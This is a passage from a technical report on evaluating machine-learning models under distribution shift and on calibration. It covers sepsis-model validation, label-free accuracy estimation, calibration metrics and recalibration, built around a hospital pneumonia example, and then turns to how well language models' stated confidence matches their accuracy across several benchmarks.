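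The results also vary between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54, little better than guessing, to 0.72.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But all four health systems had first adjusted the model using records of their own past patients, so the study can't show how it performs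 without that step.

Even after the adjustment, hospitals needed different alert cut-offs to catch the same share of sepsis cases. The model rates each patient's risk from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its cut-off at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have missed more cases. At the cut-offs that caught 60%, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

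The model's alerts may also have affected the test results. The study counts patients as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, and can therefore help produce the sepsis label that counts it as correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the four systems introduced the new model, which suggests that the effect was small. But all four had already been using alerts from the old version, so the earlier rates may include some of the same effect.

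### Estimating accuracy without labels

External validation needs labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. A hospital usually has plenty of unlabelled images from a new unit, along with the model's outputs for them. Several methods are designed to estimate accuracy from the images and outputs alone.

The simplest way to estimate accuracy on new images is to average the model's confidence scores. This works if the scores are well calibrated on those images, but a shift in the data often makes the scores too high.

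Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a confidence cut-off to estimate accuracy in a new setting. They choose the cut-off using labelled data from the original setting, so that the share of outputs scoring below it equals the share that are wrong. The pneumonia model made 50 errors on 1,000 images, so the cut-off goes where 50 images score below it. If 120 of 1,000 images from the intensive care unit score below the same cut-off, the estimated accuracy there is 88%. The 50 low-scoring images don't have to be the 50 errors. The method only needs the number of low-scoring images to match the number of errors in the unit as well, so it can give a good estimate there without showing which outputs are wrong.

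Garg and colleagues tested this on image and text models by comparing the estimates with the true accuracy. For natural shifts of ImageNet, such as the new test set that Recht and colleagues built, the best version was off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 points for average confidence. Its average error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the dataset, when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of the trained categories, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. The other methods had even larger errors on these images.

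Another approach is to train two models on the same data with different random seeds and estimate the error rate as the share of new inputs on which they disagree. In Garg and colleagues' comparison, the estimate was off by 6.2 points on the same ImageNet shifts and by 17.9 points on a set of Amazon reviews. The method can't detect errors that the models share. For example, two pneumonia models that both relied on the hospital's metal token could make the same mistakes and agree on nearly every image.

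*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses many models to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. When researchers plot models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on the original test, the points often lie close to a straight line. In those cases, agreement between pairs of neural networks, meaning how often they give the same answer, tends to follow the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to the agreement figures and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its original test accuracy. For example, if agreement on the new data equals 1.2 times agreement on the original test minus 25 percentage points, a model that scored 95% on the original test should score about 89% on the new data.

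*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) does not claim that the pattern is universal, and it names datasets where the line for accuracy breaks down, including Camelyon, a collection of medical images for detecting cancer. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Corso and his colleagues report on more than 500 models and three datasets, including Camelyon. After allowing for differences in training technique, they found very little correlation between accuracy on ordinary test data and robustness to shift. Developers can check without labels whether the agreement figures form a line, but they need labels to confirm that accuracy follows the same line.

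### Why every such method needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Suppose a hospital knew everything about its old distribution, including the labels, and exactly how often every possible image occurs in the new unit. It still wouldn't know the new P(y|x), the probability of pneumonia given each image. If P(y|x) can change in any way, the same images are compatible with many different accuracies. The hospital can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary model only if the hospital's assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(y|x), and in that case they also determine the best possible model for the new unit.

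In the intensive care unit, where 40% of patients have pneumonia, the model outputs "pneumonia" for about 317 of 1,000 images and "healthy" for 683. Without labels, the hospital sees only the images and these outputs, so its estimate of the model's accuracy depends on what it assumes has changed. One possible assumption, called label shift, is that pneumonia is more common but looks the same as before. Under that assumption, the model still finds 75% of cases and wrongly flags the same share of healthy patients, so the hospital can infer that there are 400 cases, that the model misses 100 of them, and that its accuracy is 88.3%.

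Another common assumption, covariate shift, is that the mix of images has changed but any given image is as likely to show pneumonia as before. To estimate accuracy under this assumption, researchers give more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. In a simple version that compares cases only by the model's output, 75% of "pneumonia" outputs and 97.2% of "healthy" outputs are right, as in the test. The estimated accuracy is then 90.2%, with 19 missed cases of pneumonia. The two accuracy estimates differ by less than two points, but the first implies five times as many missed cases.

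Later work has tried other assumptions and sources of evidence. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines a model's confidence with how widely its outputs spread over the possible answers. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate program on many labelled datasets to predict a model's accuracy from measurements of the shift. This helps to the extent that new shifts resemble those in the program's training data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that most earlier methods rely only on the model being tested, whose outputs the shift may have biased. It adds evidence from a large general-purpose model, which may make its own errors on the new data.

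*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a detector's error rate by comparing its outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. Most estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true rate, but that margin is twice the pneumonia model's error rate in its original test. The training mix would be a poor reference for the intensive care unit, because pneumonia is four times as common there. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimation methods commonly assume that P(y|x), the probability of a label given the input, stays the same. It addresses cases where the population changes and faults appear in the data at the same time.

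The hospital can use a few labels to tell covariate shift from label shift, which it can't do with any of these methods. If a radiologist checked 50 of the unit's "healthy" outputs, chosen at random, the hospital should expect one or two errors under covariate shift and about seven under label shift.

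## How calibration is measured and what it guarantees

Confidence scores can stand in for missing labels only if they are calibrated. A model is calibrated on a distribution if, for every score s that it gives,

P(correct | score = s) = s.

The vertical bar means "given that". A hospital with a calibrated model can expect about 200 errors among 1,000 outputs scored 0.8, and plan for them.

The hospital can read the number from the pneumonia model's last layer as the patient's risk of pneumonia. With a cut-off of 0.5, the confidence score is the risk itself when the output is "pneumonia", and one minus the risk when the output is "healthy". A risk of 0.1 is thus a confidence of 0.9 in "healthy". Risks can be calibrated too: of all patients with a risk of 0.1, 10% should have pneumonia. (Language models that answer in free text need other ways of producing a score, which the next section covers.)

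### Reliability diagrams and ECE

To check calibration, the hospital needs held-out outputs whose right answers it knows. Because hardly any two images get exactly the same score, it sorts the outputs into bins of similar scores. For each bin, it calculates the average score and the share of outputs that were correct. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average score, with one point or bar per bin. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

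Suppose the hospital does this for the 1,000 outputs in its test, of which 950 were correct.

| Confidence score | Outputs | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.66 | 76 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 0.85 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 800 | 0.99 | 784 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of outputs. If bin b contains n_b of the n outputs, then

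ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in b − average score in b|.

For the table, this is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.023. The top bin adds more to the total than the middle one, although its gap is only a fifth as large. The diagram alone wouldn't show this because it doesn't include how many outputs each bin contains, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out.

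### How the bins affect the result

If the hospital put all 1,000 outputs into one bin, the average score would be 0.943 and the share correct 0.950, so the ECE would fall from 0.023 to 0.007. The model would be unchanged, but its overconfidence at high scores would cancel part of its underconfidence at lower scores. Merging bins can hide miscalibration in this way, and it never raises the ECE.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and a bin contains ten outputs with a score of 0.8. The share correct will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, through chance alone. With 1,000 outputs in the bin, the average miss is about 0.01. ECE uses the absolute size of each miss, so misses in opposite directions don't cancel, and a small test makes a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

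*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that these biases can reverse a comparison between models. Among many versions of one family of image models, the more accurate versions had either lower or higher ECE, depending on the number of bins. The upward bias from chance is largest for models that are right about half the time, because their measured accuracy varies most from sample to sample. With many bins, a less accurate model can therefore look worse calibrated than it is.

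ECE can also jump when a model's scores barely change, a flaw that more data wouldn't fix. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example that fits the hospital well. Suppose there are only two possible images, equally common, one healthy and one with pneumonia. A model that gives both a risk of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the healthy image's risk falls to 0.499 and the other's rises to 0.501, both scores become slightly more accurate. But none of the patients at 0.499 have pneumonia and all of those at 0.501 do, so the ECE, calculated without bins, jumps from 0 to 0.499. With bins of equal width, the ECE is 0 if the number of bins is odd, because both images fall in the middle bin, and about 0.5 if it is even.

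Błasiok and colleagues propose a different target: the smallest average amount by which the scores would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. In the example it is 0.001. Nobody can calculate this distance exactly from scores and labels alone, because it also depends on which inputs receive which scores. But they identify three measures that are small when the distance is small and large when it is large:

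- Interval calibration error tries different ways of binning and takes the smallest sum of the binned ECE and the bin width.
- Smooth calibration error weights the errors by a function that may change only gradually with the score, and takes the largest average error that any such function gives.
- Laplace kernel calibration error compares outputs in pairs, and gives more weight to pairs with similar scores.

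Interval calibration error only loosely approximates the true distance from calibration. It is never below the true distance, but it can be as high as four times the square root of that distance, so a true distance of 0.01 could give an error of up to 0.4. Błasiok and colleagues prove that any measure using only scores and labels must have a gap of roughly this kind.

They also advise people who want to keep using bins to add the bin width to the ECE, which gives an upper limit on the true distance. The widest bins in the hospital's table span 0.2, so the table shows only that the scores are within 0.223 of calibrated ones, even before allowing for chance. Bins 0.01 wide would add only 0.01, but they would spread the 1,000 outputs over 50 bins, an average of 20 in each. A strong guarantee of calibration therefore takes far more labelled cases than an estimate of accuracy does. Many other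 measures exist, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) concludes that no single framework covers them all.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is an older measure that needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If a model predicts a 70% risk of pneumonia for a patient, the squared difference is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the patient has pneumonia and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if not.

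The squares reward truthful probabilities. Suppose a patient's true probability of pneumonia is q and the model gives r. The expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only (r − q)² depends on the model, and it is smallest when r equals q. If q is 0.3, a truthful answer of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, while an answer of 0 has 0.30. If the score used absolute differences instead of squares, the truthful answer would do worse, averaging 0.42 against 0.30 for an answer of 0. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if truthful probabilities give the best expected score. Another proper scoring rule is the log loss, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer.

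If patients fall into groups with exactly the same predicted risk, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's predicted risk and the share of the group who are ill. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the share of all patients who are ill, so it is high when the model separates patients into groups with very different rates of illness. Uncertainty depends only on how common the disease is. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for every model.

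The table applies the split to three ways of assigning risks to the hospital's 1,000 test patients. Two of these ways use the outputs of the model that missed 25 pneumonias and raised 25 false alarms.

| Predicted risk | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every patient | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% if the output is "pneumonia", 0% if "healthy" | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
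| 75% if the output is "pneumonia", 2.8% if "healthy" | 0 | 0.047 | 0.09 | 0.043 |

A model that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, like the constant confidence score of 0.95 described earlier, but useless for deciding whom to treat. Its ECE is 0, the best possible, while its Brier score is the worst in the table. The model that gives only risks of 0% and 100% is miscalibrated but far more useful. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures and ECE only as a secondary check.

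The Brier score can't replace a calibration check because it also reflects how hard the task is. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) note in *Beyond calibration* that a score of 0.15 may come from the best possible probabilities on a hard problem or from poor ones on an easy problem.

### Recalibrating a model

If a model's scores are miscalibrated, its developers can often correct them without retraining the network. Before the last step, a network with two possible answers produces a logit z, which can be any real number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability. Platt scaling replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b) and picks the a and b that give the lowest log loss on a set of held-out labelled cases. Temperature scaling uses σ(z/T) and fits only T. If T is 2, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.88 and a probability of 0.73 becomes 0.62. A T below 1 pushes the scores towards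 0 and 1. With more than two possible answers, temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same T.

Temperature scaling brings a model's confidence scores closer to its actual accuracy, but it never changes which answer the model gives, so accuracy stays the same. In the two-answer case, it also keeps the confidence scores in the same order, so their AUROC doesn't change and the hospital is no better at finding the 50 errors.

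Guo and colleagues made the method popular in 2017. Researchers in 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on tasks with two possible answers, but Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were overconfident. A network with 110 layers, trained to sort small photographs into 100 categories, had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much less accurate five-layer design from the 1990s. They suggest this happens because training can still lower the log loss by raising confidence once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the test images rose.

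Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which fits about 10,000 parameters instead of one, raised it to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 images available for recalibration. *Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2022) reports that temperature scaling had a similar effect on five image classifiers, lowering their ECE from 0.07–0.20 to 0.02–0.05.

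Some later networks are overconfident and others are underconfident. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models and found no general trend toward worse calibration in newer or more accurate ones. Some of the most accurate were among the best calibrated. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) found that transformers, a design adopted from language models, were underconfident on ImageNet. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, report the same of several recent networks. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its confidence scores were too low, giving it an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.016.

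Results on photographs are also a poor guide to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four network designs on four medical tasks, including detecting pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. Designs based on convolution, which scans an image for local patterns, were better calibrated than transformers on all four tasks. Recalibration helped less with pneumonia, breast cancer and retinal disease than it had with photographs. A hospital therefore can't tell from a network's design or age whether its scores are too high or too low, and has to check them on its own patients.

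### Differences between patients with the same score

A perfectly calibrated model can still give the same score to patients with very different chances of a correct output. Suppose two hospitals use the pneumonia model, and each gets the same number of outputs with a score of 0.8. At one hospital 95% of these outputs are correct, and at the other only 65% are. Together, 80% are correct, so the point for 0.8 lies on the diagonal. But a doctor at the second hospital who relies on the score will expect 20% of these outputs to be wrong, when 35% are.

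Perez-Lebel and colleagues study a measure of such differences called the grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the average squared gap between each case's true probability and the average true probability of all cases with the same score. If every case within a hospital has the same true probability, the gap is 0.15 for everyone and the grouping loss at this score is 0.15² = 0.0225. If the model gave 0.95 at one hospital and 0.65 at the other, the Brier score would improve by that amount, from 0.16 to 0.1375. The remaining 0.1375 reflects uncertainty that would remain even if the model gave every case its true probability.

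Researchers can't calculate the whole grouping loss, because it depends on true probabilities that they can't observe. But they can split the cases with a given score into groups and compare how often the outputs are correct in each. Once corrected for sampling error and binning, the differences between groups give only a lower limit on the loss, because they don't capture differences within each group. With this method, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in widely used image and language networks, especially under distribution shift.

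Multicalibration, a stricter standard that addresses the same problem, requires a model to be at least approximately calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. In the original 2018 version, these include every group that an efficient computation can identify from the inputs. A multicalibrated pneumonia model might have to be calibrated for each hospital, each age band and each type of scanner.

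Checking calibration within many groups takes a lot of labelled data. Suppose the two hospitals want to check it for every combination of hospital, sex, four age bands and three scanners. That makes 48 groups, or 480 cells with ten score bins in each group. A test with 1,000 images would put about two in each cell. Checking each hospital, sex, age band and scanner separately needs only 11 groups, but the scores could still be badly wrong for a combination such as elderly men on one old scanner. Neither check covers a feature that nobody recorded.

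### Which group to use for one patient

Suppose a model gives its output for a patient's X-ray a score of 0.8. The patient is 84 and was X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. Of all outputs with that score, 80% are correct. The rate is 95% at her hospital, 78% among patients over 80, and 60% among patients X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. All four rates can be accurate at once. Only three earlier outputs with this score match her on hospital, age and machine, and two of them were correct. The exact 95% binomial confidence interval for two out of three runs from 9% to 99%.

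Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely, but its rate is less certain because it contains fewer cases. The narrowest group contains only her, and its rate is either 0 or 1, and the doctor is trying to find out which. Statisticians can combine the evidence from several groups, for instance by assuming that old age lowers the odds of a correct output by the same factor at every hospital. The accuracy of the combined figure depends on how closely that assumption holds.

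Even unlimited records of other patients wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. Suppose no two patients have the same image, so the hospital sees one outcome per image. In one possible world, every output with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being correct. In another, 80% of these outputs are certain to be correct and 20% are certain to be wrong, with no pattern that anyone could find in the images. The two worlds produce the same kind of records, and the score is calibrated in both. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that, in general, estimating the true probability for each individual is impossible. (The guarantees for sets of candidate answers described later in this report are averages over many cases too.)

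The doctor can still use the score. If she treats everyone with a score of 0.8, she can expect four in five of them to need treatment, and that may be the best policy available. But the calibration check gives her no further reason to think that this particular patient is one of those who need it.

### When the disease becomes rarer

Calibration also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have pneumonia, and the model gives a risk of 0.8 to 80 of them and to 20 of the 9,000 patients without it. The score is calibrated, since 80 of these 100 patients have pneumonia. In the summer, the share of patients with pneumonia falls from 10% to 1% and nothing else changes, which makes this a label shift. Of the next 10,000 patients, 100 have pneumonia. At the same rates as before, the model gives a risk of 0.8 to 8 of them and to 22 of the other 9,900. Only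 8 of these 30 patients, or 27%, have pneumonia.

The same calculation works for any score if the hospital uses odds. A risk of 0.8 means odds of 4:1. A patient's odds of having pneumonia before an X-ray fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, so the hospital divides 4 by 11 to get odds of 0.36:1, or a probability of 0.27. A risk of 0.1 becomes 0.01. Without this correction, "pneumonia" outputs are overconfident and "healthy" outputs underconfident. AUROC for the disease doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on how many patients are ill.

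The hospital can easily correct this shift if it knows the new rate of pneumonia. It subtracts the natural logarithm of 11, about 2.4, from every logit, which is equivalent to changing b in Platt scaling. Temperature scaling can't make this correction. It never moves a risk across 0.5, so no value of T could turn 0.8 into 0.27.

Differences this large occur in practice, for example between the two hospitals whose images Zech and colleagues pooled. But the correction is right only for label shift. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that covariate shift needs a different one. The hospital therefore has to work out what has changed before it can adjust the scores.

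### Calibration under other shifts

A shift that makes images harder to classify doesn't have to harm calibration. If a model's accuracy fell from 90% to 60% and its average confidence fell just as far, a doctor would at least have a warning. In practice, confidence usually falls less than accuracy.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) carried out an early large comparison of this effect. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift grew, and methods that improved calibration on ordinary data didn't necessarily improve it on shifted data. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that calibration suffered even where models kept some of their accuracy. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the study found that recalibration after training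 was not enough, while ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained models, did better.

Newer networks can fail in the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks on four collections of satellite and aerial images, adding five levels of artificial cloud. On clear images, the average ECE was below 0.04. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and ECE was above 0.2 for all but one network. At the fifth level, where cloud covered the whole image, accuracy was 15% and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. A calibrated network would have given low confidence scores to images with so little usable information. Temperature scaling with 400 clear images didn't fix the problem. Another method roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

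The networks that were best calibrated on clear images were hardly more likely than the others to be best calibrated under cloud. By contrast, Minderer and colleagues found that the model families with the best calibration on the ordinary ImageNet test were also the best calibrated on several shifted versions. The two results may be compatible, because many of the satellite networks had almost the same ECE on clear images, so their ranking there may have meant little.

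An underconfident model can become better calibrated under a shift. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 78% and its confidence barely moves, the two nearly match. If the developers had first raised its average confidence to 86%, the same shift would have left it about eight points overconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that several recent networks had a lower ECE on the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built than on the original one. For one of them, temperature scaling fitted on ordinary images increased ECE by 0.034 on the most heavily distorted images. The improvement without recalibration came from the drop in accuracy offsetting the initial underconfidence. When Hekler and colleagues distorted photographs of skin lesions, however, calibration got worse as accuracy fell for every design they tested.

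Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for ways to improve calibration under real shifts rather than artificial ones. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. In one task, classifying chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, the shifted X-rays differed in scanners, patients and the frequency of disease. Models that started from large, general-purpose networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of three were better calibrated than single models. For single models, the most effective step was adding a few photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for recalibration. This worked on both medical images and ordinary photographs.

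On several tasks, including the chest X-rays, the recalibration methods that did best on shifted images sometimes did substantially worse on images like those in the original data. A hospital that recalibrates its model in case its patients change may therefore get less accurate probabilities for the patients it has now.

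## How well language models know when they are right

The pneumonia model has two possible outputs, and its last layer gives a probability for each. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many replies can mean the same thing. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4, "The capital is Canberra" 0.3, "It's Canberra" 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.1. The model will name Canberra 90% of the time, although no single reply has a probability above 0.4.

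Correctness is also harder to define when a reply makes several claims. If nine out of ten are true, the reply as a whole is neither right nor wrong. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a calibration check needs only a confidence score for each output and a record of whether each output was right. Most popular benchmarks already record this, because they ask for a letter, a number or a program that passes its tests. Developers still rarely publish calibration results. The two researchers found none in the public reports on nine recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

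### Where a confidence score can come from

**Token probabilities.** At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole reply:

p(reply) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The product of a reply's token probabilities tends to be lower for longer replies. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the product for a reply of T tokens, which gives 0.9 in both cases. But the corrected score can be high even when the one word that matters has a low probability. If nine tokens have a probability of 1 and the tenth, the name of a city, has a probability of 0.3, the product is 0.3 and the corrected score is 0.89.

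Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem if the model answers immediately, because researchers can read off the probability of the letter A, B, C or D. This doesn't work if the model reasons in writing first, because once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is nearly certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. For this reason, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, moved token probabilities to an appendix after planning to use them as a main measure. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but further training to follow instructions and win the approval of human raters makes calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. Many companies also don't let outsiders see the probabilities.

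**Stated confidence.** A user can ask the model for a probability along with its answer. This works for almost any task and needs no access to the model's internals. But the model generates the number as text, so it may not reflect the model's chance of being right. The number also varies with the wording of the request. Models tend to round as people do. On one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the probabilities that ordinary chat models gave were multiples of 5%. For the three models whose token probabilities they could see, stated confidence was calibrated about as well as those probabilities, and often slightly better.

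**Agreement among repeated answers.** Because a language model picks its tokens partly at random, researchers can ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. They first group the answers by meaning, usually with a second model that checks whether two answers imply each other. The share of answers in the largest group then serves as the confidence in that answer. A related measure, semantic entropy, uses all the groups. If group k contains a share p_k of the answers, then

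semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

If seven of ten answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7 and the semantic entropy is 0.80. The entropy is 0 if all ten mean Canberra and 2.30 if all ten name different cities. Answers are grouped by meaning because ten differently worded sentences that all name Canberra would otherwise also score 2.30.

This method is suited to detecting what *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as confabulation, in which a model that lacks the knowledge to answer gives arbitrary answers that conflict across samples. It can't catch an error the model makes every time. If the training text contains a popular misconception, all ten answers may repeat it, which would make the semantic entropy 0.

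Agreement can also do well partly by telling easy questions from hard ones, which has little to do with what a particular model has learned. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested it on an open model, Marin 8B, with questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.886, close to the 0.890 of a method trained on labelled answers. When the researchers kept only questions that one saved version of the model had answered correctly and another had got wrong, the AUROC fell to 0.760 for agreement and 0.825 for the trained method. Knowing that a question is hard doesn't help on this set, because both versions faced the same questions.

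Different ways of estimating a model's internal confidence can give opposite results. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied three estimates to the same written reasoning: one from token probabilities, one that also used activations, and one from agreement among resampled continuations. When they tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on five sets of questions, the agreement estimate was highest on the legal questions, while the other two were lowest on them.

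### Stated confidence on easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues compared the stated confidence of 11 models with their accuracy, using an analysis plan they had registered in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. The nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions, because nearly all the models were underconfident on school science and reading comprehension questions but tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test.

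These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Because the question is about a random member of a population with known death rates, US government life tables give the actual probability, which is not known for a single X-ray or trivia question.

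With the one-year margin, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, and the true figure was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, the average was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it can occur without general overconfidence. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 was an extreme case. Its overconfidence grew by 10 points for every 10 points by which a question became harder, so its stated confidence hardly changed.

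LifeEval measures only part of what a user would want to know. The uncertainty comes from human lifespans, and a model can judge its size from the question, because a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one. A model that does well may still give no warning when it has misremembered a date. The researchers also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which they had no rule for scoring, although such replies are one way of expressing doubt.

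ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on questions where the difficulty is less obvious. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private to prevent leakage. A quarter were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter were exact calculations, and another asked for particular words from well-known books. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, did the same. The table shows some of the results.

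| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. It tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration, but its smoothed ECE was 0.115, compared with 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE was twice as high.

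ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compare the models with a person who guesses at random among the four options and always states 25%. That person's expected Brier score is 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems, since a perfectly calibrated model that was right 58% of the time and always stated 58% would score 0.244. Claude Sonnet 4, with about that accuracy, scored 0.251. Its ECE is better evidence that its confidence was off. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has no such excuse. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether it was right.

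On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that. The researchers count this as harmless underconfidence. It may also mean that the wording of the options hinted at the answers.

### What reasoning changes

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. On LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models did much better than the six chat models.

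| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated probability | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

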